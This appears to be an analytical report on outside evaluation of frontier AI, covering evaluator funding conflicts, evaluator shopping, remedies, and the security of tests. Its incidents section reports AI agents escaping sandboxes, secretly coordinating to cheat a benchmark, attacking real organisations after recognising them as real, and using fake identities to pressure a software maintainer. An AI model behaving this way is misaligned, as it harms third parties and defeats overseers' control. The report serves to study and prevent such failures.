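| The evaluator had black-box access | The model lacks this knowledge | The model didn't show this knowledge with the prompts we tried. It may have withheld it |
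| The developer chose the interviewees | Staff have no concerns about safety | None of the eight employees the developer let us interview raised a concern |
| AI agents read most of the transcripts | There was no sabotage | We read 300 transcripts and found no sabotage. AI agents found none in the rest, but missed half of the examples we planted |
| The developer withheld records | Monitoring worked throughout the period | Monitoring worked in the six weeks for which we saw records. The developer didn't give us the other two |

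When a report is redacted, the evaluator needs to make a different kind of statement, because it has seen evidence that its readers haven't. In its November report on automated research at Anthropic, for example, METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up the research further, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk.

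Readers of that report can't check the reasoning on one of its most important points. They can only decide how much they trust METR, which saw the evidence, and ask Anthropic to justify the redactions. If METR hadn't mentioned the redactions, readers would have had no reason to do either.

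## Who pays the evaluator, and what payment does to findings

Readers who can't check a redacted report have to trust the evaluator, so they need to know where its money comes from. Evaluators rely on donations, developer fees, investment, government contracts and free use of the models they test, usually in some combination. Each of these gives its provider leverage over the evaluator, even if the provider never intends to use it.

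### Where the money comes from

METR is funded almost entirely by donations. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026, METR announced around $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. The supporters METR lists include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British AISI. METR also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

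Most grants are much smaller. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, describes grants of $500,000 to the research nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both to test whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has a reason to praise an organisation it funds, but a developer might not have paid for such an unflattering result.

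Vals AI ranks models on professional work, and the developers of those models pay it to test them, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Rayan Krishnan, its co-founder, compares this to a student paying the College Board to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced that Vals had raised $40 million from investors at a $400 million valuation. He also wrote that revenue had grown to eight times its 2025 total, without giving an amount. He added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited Vals's results in their model cards.

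The comparison with the SAT is fair in one respect, since the College Board charges the same fee whatever the student scores. But the College Board has so many customers that it can disappoint any one of them without much loss. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing one as a customer would matter to Vals. Students can also take the SAT several times and usually send universities only their best score, and it would be bad if developers did the same with benchmarks.

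An evaluator's investors can also have conflicts of interest. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Vals's funding round and also backs LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that test their models there. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it owns shares in evaluators and in companies whose models they compare. People who use the rankings should know about these investments, although they don't show that the firm has influenced a ranking.

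Many evaluators have several kinds of income. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with AI companies such as Google and with government bodies, including Britain's science department. OpenAI's commission for FrontierMath was a contract of this kind.

Free computing is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear as a payment. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, which makes them less tempting than cash, but it would have to replace them if a developer took them away. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says that because developers give evaluators access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

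Other costs are harder for a developer to cover. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said he would have to buy information about these on a market where each one costs $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

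*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 75 system cards and found that some outside evaluators receive funding from the developers they help evaluate. It also found that funding for outside evaluations comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would explain. Two evaluators that seem to confirm each other's findings may therefore depend on the same funder.

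Funders also influence which tests exist. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to develop evaluations. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* reports that the company asked for applications in three areas, including assessments of AI safety levels, the risk tiers in Anthropic's own policy. A developer that pays for tests in this way can steer evaluators towards the risks it already has in mind, even if it never interferes with their results.

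### The shortage of people

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators' problem is partly money and that they need a viable business model. By contrast, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays an interview in which METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it had raised plenty of money but was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

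At that salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, not counting computing and offices. METR could probably afford to be much larger if it could find the staff. Smaller evaluators that depend on one $200,000 grant after another are in Venkatasubramanian's position, and they also compete with METR's salaries.

METR has been hiring, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions researchers from top doctoral programmes, contractors who became full-time staff and an experienced chief operating officer. But the embedded agreements take up a large share of its staff. The six METR employees working inside Anthropic would be about a sixth of a staff of 35, and METR also has work at OpenAI. Vals grew from 8 employees to 25 in less than a year, so about two-thirds of its staff are new.

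The shortage also creates conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a frontier developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that these people may still own shares in their old employer, which they often can't sell for a certain period. If an evaluator's employee has $2 million in a developer's shares, a report that lowers the company's value by 1 percent costs that employee $20,000. Evaluators may also hope to work for a company they are testing, which gives them a reason not to annoy it.

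### What payment did in other fields

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worry about evaluator shopping, in which a developer chooses the evaluator likely to give it the most favourable result. This gives an evaluator that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare the problem with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

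Before the housing market collapsed, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. If one agency wouldn't give a security the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top grades, and investors relied on those grades until the agencies cut them sharply as the market fell.

The history suggests that having banks pay for ratings did some of the damage, but it doesn't show how much. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an agency paid by somebody else could have made the same mistake. Isolating the effect of payment would require changing how auditors are paid in some cases but not others, then comparing the results.

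#### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

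- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were instead randomly assigned.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number would pass.

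Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly at the worst polluters.

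This is strong evidence that the arrangements around an auditor affect its findings, but weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together. The central pool might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

#### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that commissions an evaluation picks and pays the evaluator and can pick another next time, just as a plant owner in Gujarat could with an auditor. The temptation to please the client may be stronger in AI because there are so few customers. An evaluator that loses OpenAI has lost a large part of its market, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could look for another.

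AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in Gujarat in a way that matters for a remedy. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, so a second reading could show that the first was wrong. Two AI evaluators can get very different scores from the same model without either being wrong, as happened with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. This makes leniency harder to detect, because an evaluator can defend a lenient result as a reasonable choice of method.

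AI tests should be easier to repeat than measurements of smoke, which disperses. A developer can keep the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, and the evaluator can keep every transcript. A second evaluator could then rerun a random tenth of the tasks. The obstacle is that the developer would have to give the second evaluator access.

Audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, whereas most evaluations of AI models are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can decline to be evaluated. And Gujarat's auditors were little known, while METR or Apollo would suffer badly if caught slanting a result. Concern for reputation surely helps, but it did not stop the rating agencies, which were also well known, from inflating ratings.

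Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this on AI evaluators, so the size of any bias is unknown. There is no good reason to assume it is close to the gap between 7 and 59 percent. Evaluator shopping can bias results even when every evaluator is honest, so the sincerity of the people involved doesn't mean the bias is zero.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

Suppose a developer hires three evaluators to measure how often its model refuses dangerous requests. The true figure is 80 percent. All three evaluators are honest and competent, but each writes its own prompts and the model's replies vary, so their scores differ by chance. The scores are right on average, with a standard deviation, *s*, of 4 percentage points. The developer publishes only the highest score.

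If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of three exceeds the true score by an average of 3/(2√π) × *s*, or about 0.85*s*. Here that is 3.4 points, so the published score is 83.4 percent on average. With five evaluators, the average excess is 1.16*s*, or 4.7 points. The table also shows how often the developer could publish a score of at least 83 percent if a customer or regulator required it.

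| Evaluators hired | Average excess | Average published score | Chance of publishing at least 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 82.3% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 83.4% | 54% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 84.7% | 72% |

The model falls short of the minimum, but a developer that hires three evaluators will probably get a report with a passing score, and everything in that report will be true. The same arithmetic applies to a test of dangerous knowledge, except that the developer would publish the lowest score instead of the highest.

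Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, model this in the credit rating market. Every agency gives an unbiased rating, but issuers see several and disclose only the best. Unbiased ratings differ more for complex securities, so their disclosed ratings are the most inflated, and adding agencies makes the inflation worse. Many AI evaluations are complex in this way. A new agent test, where evaluators disagree about the harness and the budget, will have a larger *s* than a multiple-choice quiz.

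Real evaluators' errors aren't fully independent, because they may use some of the same questions or tools. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the excess for three evaluators falls from 0.85*s* to about 0.6*s*. But evaluators can also differ in lasting ways, which is worse. If one evaluator's method always gives scores 4 points higher than the others', a developer can discover this once and then hire only that evaluator. Even if the developer publishes every report it commissions, the scores will still be 4 points too high.

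A public register would keep developers from publishing only their favorable results. The developer would record each evaluation before it starts and publish the result whatever it is. In the example, readers could then average the three scores, which removes the bias and reduces the standard deviation from 4 points to 2.3. An honest developer would get a more precise result for money it has already spent. A register wouldn't show whether an evaluator's method is lenient. To find that out, someone has to run different evaluators' tests on the same model and compare the results.

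### Meta's stake in Scale AI

An evaluator can also acquire a conflict of interest without changing how it works. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Scale published benchmarks but earned most of its money preparing training data for developers. Its customers included Meta's rivals, whose orders revealed what they were trying to teach their models to do.

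Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with the company. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was also winding down its work with Scale, but said it had started before the deal. Scale said that it remained independent and would not share customers' data with Meta, whose shares in Scale carried no votes. Customers had no good way to check these assurances, and other suppliers were eager for the work.

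Scale's public benchmarks fared better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro eight months after the deal, and the American government institute worked with Scale on DualChem in 2026. This makes sense because anyone could inspect SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and a developer could run them without telling Scale anything.

A private safety benchmark is more like Scale's data business. To use one, a developer may have to give the benchmark's owner an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and trust the owner not to let competitors learn the model's weaknesses or release date. If a rival bought half of the owner, most developers would probably stop using the benchmark. A regulator that had written it into its rules would then be left with a test that only one company was willing to take.

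Developers could protect themselves with a licence that requires the benchmark's owner to announce any investment by a developer, and to hand the questions and past results to an independent custodian if that developer's stake exceeds, say, 10 percent. The owner's investors would dislike this, because a frontier developer is one of the most likely buyers of the company.

### Remedies

#### Living on donations alone

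The simplest remedy is for evaluators to refuse developers' money, as METR does. Because Anthropic pays METR no fee, it can't withhold one if it dislikes a report.

Donors have interests too. METR's supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led an early round of investment in Anthropic. Tallinn and many of the others who fund this work are also known for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator that depends on such donors has some reason to keep finding risks, so any pressure from them might push findings towards alarm.

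Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale that governments want. Barnes acknowledges in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR's concern for independence limits its funding options, though METR has raised far more than most. Evaluators that refuse fees still need goodwill. METR took no payment for its report on the Hugging Face breach, but it admitted that the hope of future invitations had affected how it wrote the report.

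#### Recusal

A recusal rule keeps people with a personal interest in a developer out of any work on it. An evaluator might require new staff to sell their shares in a developer, or to step aside from work on it until they can, and might also bar anyone who worked there in the past two years from that work. These rules take little effort to adopt. METR also commits to disclosing in its reports any conflicts it hasn't been able to remove.

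Strict recusal rules are difficult to apply when staff are scarce. In an organisation of 35 people, the one who understands OpenAI's training systems may have left OpenAI last year, so a strict rule would exclude the person most likely to notice something wrong. Recusal also does not address the organisation's own income, because an employee with no shares still knows which customer pays their employer.

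#### No advice for sale

Another rule would stop evaluators from selling other services to companies they test. The standard warning is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. Koivula and Tlaie describe how its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In 2000 Andersen made slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

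A similar ban in AI would affect a wide range of evaluators. Gray Swan sells protective software, Apollo is building monitoring tools, Scale sells data and Accenture promotes Claude to businesses. Each would have to give up some evaluations or some customers. They could reasonably object that the work overlaps, since a team that has just broken through a safeguard usually knows how to repair it. They might also need income from their other business to fund their evaluations.

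The best answer is probably for an evaluator to tell the developer everything it finds, as SecureBio did when OpenAI's model stopped refusing, but not to sell the repair and then grade it. Even free advice can create a conflict of interest. METR has advised developers on writing their safety policies, so it could end up reviewing whether a company has followed a policy that METR helped to shape.

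#### Pooled funds that assign evaluators

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is a common fund. Developers pay into it, and the fund chooses and pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025 that was about $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate so that none worked with the same developer for too long.

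The contribution would grow with the industry's capital spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. But this is an awkward measure, because a developer that rents computing power instead of building data centres would pay very little, however dangerous its models were. Companies also use the same data centres for AI and ordinary cloud services, and each would decide how much of the cost to count as AI spending.

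Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to start the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would instead make payment compulsory by law and keep both developers and evaluators out of the fund's governance. Their plan works roughly as follows:

1. A public or independent body decides which evaluators are qualified for which kinds of work.
2. A separate administrator collects fees from developers, on a sliding scale.
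3. Qualified evaluators submit a plan for each evaluation. The administrator first checks the quality of the plans and only then compares prices, so that the cheapest doesn't win automatically.
4. The developer can object to the choice if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
5. The evaluator gets paid for following its plan, whatever it finds.

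The last step also rules out bonuses for finding more failures, since these would reward evaluators for padding their reports with trivial ones. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use. This is sensible because the repeat measurements may have mattered a lot in Gujarat.

The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite are less encouraging than they look. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but these fund the supervision of auditors, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, began with $130 million in a trust that Meta can't take back, but it needs further contributions from Meta to keep going. A British rule comes closer, since it lets the Financial Conduct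 Authority appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

The fund may also have few evaluators to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the private side of the field as a small number of specialised evaluators, often focused on particular risks. If only one or two can test a model's knowledge of virology, the fund has hardly any choice, and rotation would mean replacing the best team with a worse one. Kalkar and colleagues note that there are no established qualifications or proficiency tests for evaluators, so the body in the first step would have little to base its decisions on.

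A fund would also concentrate power. An administrator who favoured lenient evaluators would undermine reports across the field, not just those of one evaluator, so developers would have a strong reason to lobby over who was appointed. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, and a compulsory fund would create a lot of work for such organisations, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

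#### Keeping commercial evaluators

Commercial evaluators can reply that these remedies would leave too few people to do enough testing. A company can raise money from investors, hire quickly, and build software it can reuse for the next customer. Vals, for example, tripled its staff in six months. A fund that has to invite bids, compare plans and hear objections will struggle to finish before a launch, and a developer that releases a model every two months won't wait for it.

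Steady income can also make an evaluator more independent. Suppose one evaluator earns $10 million a year, split equally among four developers. Another also earns $10 million, but only $250,000 comes from each of those developers and the rest comes from 200 banks, hospitals and law firms. If each evaluator offends one developer and loses its business, the first loses a quarter of its income and the second loses 2.5 percent. The second evaluator's other customers also want accurate results, because they have to use the models they choose.

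Rating agencies worked this way until about 1970, when they began charging issuers instead of investors, partly because investors could pass the ratings on to others for free. An AI evaluator would face the same problem. If it publishes its results, few customers will pay for them, but if it sells them privately, the public won't find out which models are dangerous. It could publish its safety results and charge businesses for tests on their own work, and Vals seems to be moving in this direction. In August, Vals announced both new benchmarks for frontier risks and a product that lets any customer build a private coding test.

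For that to work, customers need to know how much an evaluator depends on the companies it tests. A commercial evaluator could publish the share of its revenue and free computing that comes from each developer, and any stakes that developers or their investors hold in it. One of Vals's new risk benchmarks covers AI systems that improve themselves. Vals built it with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers. CoreWeave's business depends on how fast those developers grow, so readers should know what CoreWeave contributed and whether it influenced the questions.

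## Testing without causing harm or leaks

Developers also have to trust evaluators, because letting one test a model is risky. The evaluator may hold an unreleased model with its safeguards off, documents that a rival would pay for, and prompts that get dangerous answers. If it tests hacking, it also runs agents whose task is to break into computers. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real people and organisations during tests run by, among others, a developer, a commercial evaluator and a government institute.

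### The Hugging Face breach

In July, several OpenAI models taking a cyber-security test escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the benchmark and helped each other through an internal message board without OpenAI's knowledge. METR's investigators later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

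OpenAI was running this test itself, so keeping a test in-house doesn't make it safe. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI says it didn't trace the attack to its agents until 20 July.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own cyber-security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, which sells tests of models' hacking ability.

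The models were attempting "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they attack a fictional network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop.
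- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
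- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cyber-security tests that day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

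Both companies were at fault. Irregular supplied the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic wrote the misleading prompt and supplied models without their usual filters and monitoring. Either could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the runs. Anthropic accepted this and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to approach preventing another incident, but it doesn't settle what each company owes the organisations the models attacked.

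Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later view is more convincing, because a bad set-up explains why Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real.

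### One evaluator, several developers

In early August, Meta disclosed a similar incident. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it had changed the other company's internal systems. According to IBM, Irregular replied that the model had neither escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) nor carried out a sophisticated attack. OpenAI acknowledged a similar case in Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* names GPT-5.6 Sol as the OpenAI model.

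In mid-August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which traces its customers' disclosures to one scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name without noticing that a little-known website already used it. The model's instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, but in a handful of runs a model attacked the real website instead.

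Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the log of a hacking test is full of intended attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

Irregular's postmortem drew heavy criticism. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that several incidents with the same cause are still several incidents. Irregular gave no total, and he found nothing in its post that an outsider could check. Anthropic's disclosure supports part of his complaint, because the three incidents it reported each involved a different scenario and Irregular explained only one in any detail. Irregular says it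 made sure the affected parties knew, but doesn't say who they were or when they found out.

Even a failure rate below one in 10,000 can be too high, because evaluators run these tests thousands of times. Suppose a faulty test leads to a real attack in one run in 20,000, and a developer runs it 10,000 times before a release. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If three developers each run the same test that many times, the chance rises to about 78 percent.

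Developers that share an evaluator get comparable results because they use the same environment, but any mistake in that environment affects all of them. A repair reaches them just as easily, and Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure. But it also says it delayed its own account until the relevant customers had commented publicly. A contract should let an evaluator warn every customer about a fault immediately, without naming the customer that discovered it.

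### AISI's 122 runs

Tests run by government evaluators can also go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI hadn't sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

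Judging by the numbers, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs weren't independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents built on what earlier ones had left. The counts therefore don't show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave.

Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents sometimes exceeded them even when they had everything they needed. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

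The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times. The Record contrasts this disclosure with Irregular's vagueness. AISI may have found it easier to be frank because it has no paying customers to protect.

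### Internet access and other changes

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. This is true, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. But evaluators can often supply what the model needs without a connection. AISI's agents needed to download tools, for example, and an evaluator could put copies inside the sandbox. If something is still missing, the evaluator can report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

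Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run hacking tests without internet access by default. It paused their cyber-security tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and resumed them once it had new rules in place. The rules apply to every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. The evaluator runs the test in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, and checks this before every evaluation. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
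2. Before the real test, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. The evaluator confirms that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.
4. The prompt states which targets and actions the model may use. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
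5. An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model breaks the limits.

The wording of the fourth rule matters because a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. An instruction still applies even if the evaluator has set up the connection incorrectly.

These rules would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI. They protect less well against a model that finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's model did, although the escape test might reveal the flaw first. Anthropic also admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year.

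AISI has adopted similar measures, including live monitoring and tighter network controls. Irregular disabled the faulty scenario, expanded its manual review, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about security. It has also promised a white paper on best practice.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Agents that misbehave are only part of the problem, since people can steal or leak what an evaluator holds. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts about these risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate how much each kind of access contributes to eight risks:

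- **Theft:** someone copies the model.
- **Rebuilding:** someone learns enough about its training to make a similar one.
- **Tampering:** someone alters the model itself.
- **Bypass:** someone gets past its safeguards.
- **Misuse:** someone uses it to cause real harm.
- **Exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by accident.
- **Credentials:** someone steals an evaluator's login details.
- **Persistence:** access continues after the work has ended.

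| What the evaluator can access | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Bypass | Misuse | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model's internals, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model's internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
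| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means the attack or leak would be significantly harder without this access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "Low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means Hurel and colleagues gave no rating.

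The top row of the table rates the risk of theft "Medium" because someone with ordinary access could ask a model a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the answers. The risk is "High" where an evaluator can read a model's internals, because anyone who can copy the weights gets the model itself. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators work on weights inside a secure enclave or an environment that blocks exports. They also recommend logging each session, screening staff, and requiring evaluators by contract to destroy the data. Rules without technical barriers are weak protection. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the model's weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

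The "High" rating for exposure of test data and results is more surprising, because an evaluator may need only ordinary access to produce them. Suppose a red team finds 40 prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards and saves them in a shared folder with the wrong permissions. Anyone who finds the folder has 40 working attacks, even though nobody has stolen the model. The recommended measures include security training, a duty to notify the developer, and software that detects sensitive data leaving the evaluator's systems.

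For the risks that affect almost every kind of access, Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security measures: hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access. They also want contracts to protect researchers who act in good faith and to set a deadline, measured in hours, for telling the developer about dangerous abilities.

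The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and Google supported the work. The report, published in May 2026 before the summer's incidents, deliberately focused on what people do rather than on models that misbehave. As a result, "Tools and connections", which includes network access, has no rating for misuse or accidental exposure, although an internet connection was central to the incidents at Irregular and AISI. The report assigns all the technical measures to developers, but the environment that failed in Anthropic's tests was Irregular's. A revised version should add a column for models that exceed their limits and give evaluators technical duties of their own.

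### What each side should ask for

Before handing over a model, a developer should check that:

- the evaluator can demonstrate that its sandbox is sealed, and will repeat the demonstration before each evaluation;
- no fictional name or address in the test belongs to a real organisation on the day of the run;
- someone has solved each task by the intended route;
- a person is on duty whenever agents are running, with the authority to stop them;
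- only named staff can use the model, and their access ends when the work does;
- the evaluator has said where it will keep transcripts and successful attacks, and when it will delete them;
- the evaluator will report any incident within a fixed number of hours, and any relevant fault it discovers while working for another customer.

The evaluator should ask for a written description of the model's safeguards and of every instruction the developer adds. If Anthropic and Irregular had compared such a description with the actual environment, they would probably have noticed that one of them thought internet access was off. The evaluator also needs to see the model's reasoning during the run, since a monitor that checks only actions may not flag an attack until it has started.

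An evaluator should ask the developer what problems it has already seen in the model's behavior. In earlier system cards, Anthropic had described both of the failings it later blamed for the incidents, so an evaluator could have planned for them. The evaluator should also refuse a deadline that leaves no time for safety checks. If it has 48 hours and needs 12 to test the sandbox and the tasks, only 36 remain for the evaluation, and the developer has to accept fewer runs or a later launch.

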